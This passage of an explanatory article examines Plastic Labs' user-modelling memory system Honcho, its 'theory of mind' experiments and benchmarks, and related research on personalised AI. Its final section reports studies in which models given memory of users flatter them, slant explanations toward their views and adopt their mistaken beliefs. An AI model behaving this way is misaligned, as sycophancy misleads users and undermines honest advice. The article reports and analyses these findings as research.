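| Inductive | A pattern that is probably true | Erin often runs in the mornings |
| Abductive | A likely explanation of what someone does | Erin takes active care of her health |

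Each conclusion must include its evidence and can rest only on more certain conclusions. The model may use the fact that Erin exercises regularly to support the idea that she cares about her health, but not the reverse. This improves on the 2023 method, which saved its inferences as facts. A developer can now let an application ask about the daughter's football without letting it act on the guess that Erin "probably has a growth mindset".

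The labels are only as reliable as the reasoning behind them, and the company's example contains a mistake. It lists "Erin reads books" as a deductive conclusion, but she finished this one while running, so she was presumably listening to it. The example then uses "reads while exercising" as evidence that Erin values education. The mistake is harmless here, but it shows why the company is too optimistic when it talks of "reaching certainty" about people, since even valid logic can't provide certainty when it starts from a model's interpretation of casual conversation.

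Another reason for caution was the company's own test six months earlier, which suggested that training models for technical reasoning might make them worse at predicting people.

Plastic Labs trained a small model, Neuromancer XR, to draw only explicit and deductive conclusions. Before this training, the model had inferred that a woman called Joanna was probably seeking reassurance about whether she could keep a pet. The company had encouraged this sort of inference in early 2024, but now counted it as a failure because the output presented a guess as a certainty.

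That objection is fair, but it left little theory of mind in Neuromancer XR's conclusions. The company acknowledged that these mostly rephrase the text, whereas theory of mind requires information that isn't there. It planned a second model for inductive and abductive conclusions.

### Honcho 3 and the fading of "theory of mind"

Honcho 3, released in January 2026, divides the work into three parts. The first records what people state explicitly. The second, which the company calls dreaming, runs in the background, where it draws the other three kinds of conclusion and forms hypotheses to test against later messages. The third answers queries from applications by searching everything Honcho has stored.

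Dreaming brings back something like the 2023 cycle of guessing and checking, but outside the conversation. Bloom produced a new thought before every reply, whereas an application that uses Honcho 3 may have to wait until the next dream for a new insight into its user, unless it queries Honcho directly or infers the insight itself.

The company has used the term "theory of mind" less over time. In its original May 2025 announcement, it said that Honcho was "always running theory of mind inference" on what users wrote, and it advertised for an engineer to train theory of mind models. In a later version, Honcho is "always reasoning" and the engineer will train reasoning models. The company's careers page kept the older description.

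On the newer Honcho blog, the term still appears in the August 2025 post about Neuromancer XR, but the July 2026 guide doesn't use it. The guide recommends Honcho for assistants that build a relationship with each user, tutors that track progress, personal memory shared between tools, and shared memory for teams. The guide's tutor resembles Bloom but adds a teacher. Students play through historical simulations while a mentor adapts to each of them, and the teacher can see which misconceptions recur.

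The company has changed its vocabulary more than its aim. In December 2025, it said it wanted Honcho to answer questions such as "What does this person want?" and "What would surprise them?" It also said that the memory benchmarks it had just reported don't test whether it can.

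## Do experiments show that modelling the user helps?

Plastic Labs has published two experiments on whether a language model predicts people better when it has more information about them. The results of both supported user modelling, but the experiments were small, and the first has statistical problems. Other researchers have since run larger studies. Some found that personalised AI does better work, and several found that it also flatters people more.

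### How the 2023 method works

Developmental psychologists think babies learn partly by noticing when something happens that they didn't expect, which they call violation of expectation. Leer and colleagues wanted a language model to learn about Bloom's users in the same way. Their software repeated these steps as the conversation went on:

1. The model writes a thought about the user's state of mind, the messages the user might send next, and what else it would help to know.
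2. The software uses that last part to search its stored facts about the user.
3. In a separate request, the model revises its thought in light of those facts.
4. When the user replies, the model compares the reply with its revised prediction and explains what it got wrong.
5. The model turns this explanation into one or more new facts, and the software stores any that it doesn't already have.

For example, Bloom might predict that a student will ask about a difficult paragraph, but the student asks whether they can skip to the conclusion. The model could infer that the student is short of time, save this as a fact and use it in the next prediction. But the student may have been bored, and the method doesn't check an explanation before storing it.

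The method uses metacognitive prompting twice, once to make the prediction and once to learn from the prediction's mistakes. Leer and colleagues reported that this prompting helped the model take context into account, but they didn't test it separately from the rest of the method.

### The test on Bloom

Leer and colleagues ran two versions of Bloom on its website. One used the full method, while the other predicted the user's next message from the current conversation alone. They kept only conversations of three or more turns, leaving 59 with the full method and 55 without it. GPT-4 both made the predictions and judged their accuracy.

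| GPT-4's rating | With the method (329 messages) | Without it (637 messages) |
|---|---|---|
| Very accurate | 10.6% | 15.1% |
| Somewhat accurate | 23.7% | 12.1% |
| Neutral | 5.2% | 3.5% |
| Poor | 27.4% | 26.7% |
| Wrong | 33.1% | 42.7% |

Leer and colleagues counted the top two ratings as good and the bottom two as bad, and left out the neutral ones. With the method, 113 of 312 predictions (36%) were good, compared with 173 of 615 (28%) without it. Most predictions were bad in both versions.

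The method produced fewer wrong predictions, but also fewer very accurate ones. The whole gain in good predictions came from the "somewhat" rating, whose share nearly doubled, from 12.1% to 23.7%. Leer and colleagues understate this increase as 51%, apparently because they divided the old share by the new one. They also call the fall in "very" ratings slight, although it was almost a third. The method may have made the model slightly better at understanding users, or it may have made its predictions vaguer and therefore easier to get somewhat right.

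Leer and colleagues used a chi-square test to check whether the difference could be chance. The test compares the actual counts with those expected if the method had no effect. For a table like theirs, researchers usually call a result above 3.84 significant. The formula in the paper gives about 6.35, but the paper reports 5.97, which matches the same calculation with a common adjustment called a continuity correction. Both figures are above 3.84, so the result is significant either way.

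A more serious problem is that the test treats all 927 messages as independent, although they came from only 114 conversations. A student who answers every question with "yes" is easy to predict throughout, so 20 messages from that student tell us much less than one message from each of 20 students. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the chi-square by a design effect. If every conversation has *m* messages, and ratings within a conversation have a correlation of *r*, the design effect is 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*.

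A design effect above about 1.65 would bring the test statistic of 6.35 below the significance threshold. With about eight messages per conversation, a correlation of only 0.09 between messages in the same conversation would be enough. Leer and colleagues don't report this correlation, but one that size would be unsurprising, so the result may not be significant.

Even if the improvement is real, the test can't show that learning from surprise caused it. The control version made fewer requests to the model and had no stored facts, so saving ordinary facts about users or making extra requests might have worked just as well. The two groups also had different conversations, because Bloom used its revised thoughts when it replied. A tutor that asks narrower questions gets more predictable answers, even if it doesn't understand the student.

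Conversations that used the method were also about half as long, averaging 5.6 recorded messages rather than 11.6. Leer and colleagues attribute this mainly to the method's slowness, which is plausible. But students who leave sooner may get less from a tutor, even one that predicts them better, and the experiment didn't measure learning.

Leer and colleagues describe GPT-4's ratings as a naive assessment. They suggest using open models in future, so that researchers could calculate the probability the model assigned to the user's actual words and would not need a judge.

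### Predicting a colleague's next message

In February 2025, Plastic Labs made the test multiple choice so that it didn't need a judge. *Can AI Models Predict What You'll Say Next* describes a test built from 123 snippets of conversation in the team's private Discord channels, each with 6 to 10 messages between two people. Models had to pick the real next message from four options, three of which Claude 3.7 Sonnet had made up. In the published example, Leer suggests judging a user model by how it bets in a prediction market, and the model being tested has to pick Trost's reply.

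The company tested each model with the snippet alone, with the previous 50 or 100 messages as well, and with a personality profile of about one paragraph that a smaller model had written from those messages. Extra context helped virtually every model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best, getting nearly 60% right with the profile, compared with 25% for guessing. For most models, the profile worked at least as well as the messages, but GPT-4.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did better with the messages.

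This is better evidence than the Bloom test, because it tested each model on the same snippets and options with and without the profile. It also supports the idea behind Honcho that a short description of a person can replace a long history. But all the messages came from a team of 5 to 10 people who talk about the same projects every day. A profile based on someone's recent messages could help by showing what they are working on or how they write, without giving any insight into their mind.

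Claude 3.7 Sonnet may also have had an advantage because it wrote the false options and could have recognised its own style. Plastic Labs acknowledges this, but argues that Claude's score is more notable because it had to reject false options it had written itself. The problem makes the ranking of models doubtful, but it matters less for the measured benefit of context, since the false options stayed the same when the context changed.

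The company's error bars cover only the effect of shuffling the options, not the choice of snippets. With 123 snippets, a score of 60% has a margin of error of about nine points, so small differences between models are weak evidence that one is better than another.

### Does more reasoning help?

The reasoning version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which works through a problem at length before answering, scored 10 to 15 points lower on the Discord test than the ordinary version. Plastic Labs suggested that training models for mathematics and coding might make them worse at understanding people.

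The company also wrote that reasoning models, including Claude's, scored "well below random performance". This doesn't fit its own figures, because a score 10 to 15 points below nearly 60% is about 45% to 50%, well above the 25% that guessing would achieve.

Later research gives the company's suggestion some support. Gong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question*, compared reasoning and non-reasoning models on three theory of mind tests. The reasoning models did better on one test, worse on another, and had mixed results on the third, which includes long chains of beliefs about other people's beliefs. OpenAI's o3 scored 0.838 on the third test at its lowest reasoning effort and 0.693 at its highest.

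Some of these failures may be due to how the models were tested. Gong and colleagues limited answers to 2,048 tokens wherever they could adjust the length. On the hardest test, the wrong answers from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 cluster at 8,000 to 10,000 characters, or roughly 2,048 tokens, so the model may sometimes have hit the limit before it reached an answer. Reasoning models also improved markedly when the researchers removed the multiple-choice options, so the format of the Discord test may have put them at a disadvantage.

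The content of a model's reasoning seems to matter more than its length. *OmniSimulator* (2026) reports that switching on the thinking mode of several Qwen3 models led to little or no consistent improvement in how well they simulated users. The models often wrote generic justifications instead of working out the user's state of mind. This supports telling a model which questions about the user to consider, as metacognitive prompting does.

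Six months after the Discord test, Plastic Labs made reasoning the basis of its approach to memory. The two positions are compatible, since a model could be good at drawing conclusions from what people have said and still bad at guessing someone's next message. But the company would need to show that the resulting user models predict people better than a simple profile does, and the scores it published later that year do not measure that.

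### Why memory scores don't settle the question

In December 2025, Plastic Labs reported Honcho's results on three memory benchmarks. LongMem S has 500 questions, each about details scattered through roughly 115,000 tokens of chat. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, got 62.6% right when it had the whole chat in its context window, and 90.4% with Honcho.

Gemini 3 Pro, a much stronger model, got 92.0% alone and 92.6% with Honcho, a difference of three questions. The company said it wasn't impressed by the improvement. Honcho also cut the estimated cost of the Gemini test from $115 to about $47, which is a good reason to use it but doesn't show that it understands anyone.

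On LoCoMo, whose conversations average only 16,000 tokens, Honcho scored 89.9% and Haiku alone scored 83.9%. BEAM uses much longer conversations and gives partial credit, with a top score of 1. On its shortest version, Honcho scored 0.630 and Haiku alone scored 0.53. On the longest, with 10 million tokens, Honcho scored 0.406, compared with 0.266 for the best system in the original BEAM paper. Plastic Labs' product page gives slightly different BEAM scores, such as 0.409 for the longest version.

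These are good results for finding information in a long history. But the company ran LongMem S and the three longer BEAM tests with dreaming switched off, so those scores can't show whether the conclusions Honcho draws in the background help. Remembering a fact about a user also doesn't require understanding them, since a system can recall that someone turned down a job in Leeds without knowing why.

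### Where independent studies found gains

*Personalized AI Scaffolds Synergistic Multi-Turn Collaboration in Creative Work* (Kelley, De Cremer and Riedl, 2025) measured the quality of people's work instead of a model's predictions. The researchers randomly assigned 331 people to write a marketing plan with a generic, partly personalised or fully personalised assistant. The fully personalised assistant received a description of the person's psychology, skills and way of working. People who used it wrote plans that scored 0.59 points higher on the researchers' measure of quality (p = 0.005). A language model scored the plans, but its ratings agreed fairly well with those of 200 human experts.

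This is strong evidence that a description of the user can improve real work. But Kelley and colleagues got their information from a survey and an interview, whereas Leer wanted to infer it from ordinary conversation instead of asking users for it. Kelley and colleagues also argue that the benefit doesn't require the AI to have a literal theory of mind, which is close to Leer's view that usefulness matters more than whether models "have" one.

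Programming provides a test of something much closer to Honcho. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ToM-SWE*, paired a coding agent with a second agent that infers what the programmer wants and keeps a user model from one session to the next. They tested it on 500 software bugs with deliberately vague instructions. GPT-5 played the programmers, each of whom had a history of past sessions. The coding agent fixed 59.7% of the bugs with its partner and 18.1% without. (The paper's introduction gives 57.4% and 13.5%, but the gap is large either way.)

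Letting the coding agent search the old sessions itself worked less well, and with one model it lowered the success rate from 18.7% to 14.4%. This supports Plastic Labs' view that an application needs conclusions about its user as well as a searchable record. However, the simulated programmers knew the full details of each bug, and some would answer only one question at a time. The partner may have helped largely by getting those details out of them, which would be useful, but real programmers often don't know the details.

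Zhou and colleagues also had 17 professional developers use the system in their own work for three weeks. The developers accepted 74% of its 174 suggestions outright and another 12% with changes. This is encouraging, although without a control group we can't tell whether they got more done.

### Can models learn enough about people?

In *ThoughtTrace*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) collected users' own accounts of what they were thinking, which Leer and colleagues didn't have. While chatting with an AI, 1,058 people privately noted why they had sent a message or what they thought of the reply. These notes revealed 1,000 cases of dissatisfaction, compared with only 450 in the users' messages. Leer is therefore right that people never type much of what an application needs to know.

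When three leading models could read the notes, their predictions of users' next messages improved from 21.6 to 30.6 on a 100-point similarity scale. Some of this gain is unsurprising, since someone who privately wishes for more detail will probably ask for it. But the models were poor at working out users' thoughts for themselves. On a scale from 1 to 5, where 3 means a partial match, their guesses scored 2.93 for users' reasons and 2.54 for users' reactions. Jin and colleagues observed people for only two tasks of about ten minutes each, so a user model with months of history might do better.

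However, more information doesn't always help. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) tested language models that imitate particular people. The models predicted individuals' responses with an accuracy of 0.748 when given rich personal data and 0.746 when given only demographic information, such as age and sex. Random answers scored 0.629. The models may have been relying on stereotypes even when they had much better information.

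Users' impressions don't reliably show whether an AI knows them. In the marketing study, 72% of people with the generic assistant thought it had tailored its answers to them. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people talk to an AI about relationships on five consecutive days. Some used a version that remembered earlier conversations or knew their answers to a survey, and others used one that knew nothing about them. Repeated use had more effect than personalisation on how useful, competent and close to them the AI seemed.

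### Flattery and wrong assumptions

An AI that knows what someone believes can use this to explain things better, or it can agree with them too much, which researchers call sycophancy. For *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) collected two weeks of real chats from 38 people and had several models give personal advice with and without a memory profile drawn from those chats. The profile increased overly agreeable advice by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT-4.1 Mini. GPT-5.1 showed no significant change, so the problem isn't inevitable.

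Jain and colleagues also asked the models to explain political topics. The models slanted their explanations towards a user's views only when they had inferred those views correctly, so better theory of mind could make this kind of sycophancy worse.

Memory software can make the problem worse through what it leaves out. In *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) generated conversations in which a user expressed a mistaken belief, then asked models a related question. When GPT-5.2 could read the earlier chat, it switched to the user's mistaken view on 5.7% of the moral questions it had answered correctly without any history. This rose to 41.2% with the memory system Mem0, and to 34.3% and 18.1% with two other systems. The effect was much smaller on science questions, where Mem0 raised the rate from 1.1% to 3.5%.

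Bensal and colleagues attribute most of the problem to how these systems extract facts, because they tend to save the user's claim and lose the assistant's objection. Sycophancy fell sharply when the user had admitted the mistake, and correct beliefs in memory often helped models correct their own errors. The researchers didn't test Honcho. It labels what a person said separately from what follows from it, which might help, but a model can still defer to a false belief that Honcho has accurately recorded.

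Personalised systems also bring up what they know about the user when it isn't relevant, so a good user model has to include some sense of when not to use that information. *OP-Bench* (2026) measured this problem along with repetition and sycophancy, and found that adding memory lowered models' scores by 26% to 61%. Systems that summarise memories or model the user tended to do worse than those that simply search old messages. *ToM-SWE* found the opposite, probably because its coding tasks rewarded using the programmer's history, while *OP-Bench* penalises using personal information where it doesn't belong.

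A wrong guess about the user can do more damage when an agent acts on it. *iPrefBench* (2026) tests agents on phone tasks in which some details depend on the user's preferences. It reports that Claude Sonnet 5 failed 79 tasks, and that 89% of these failures involved a missed or mistaken judgement about the user. The benchmark's tasks were chosen to require such judgements, so the figure doesn't show how often such mistakes spoil ordinary tasks. In some cases the agent should have inferred a preference from the user's history. In others the history didn't contain the answer, and the agent accepted the app's default or guessed when it should have asked.
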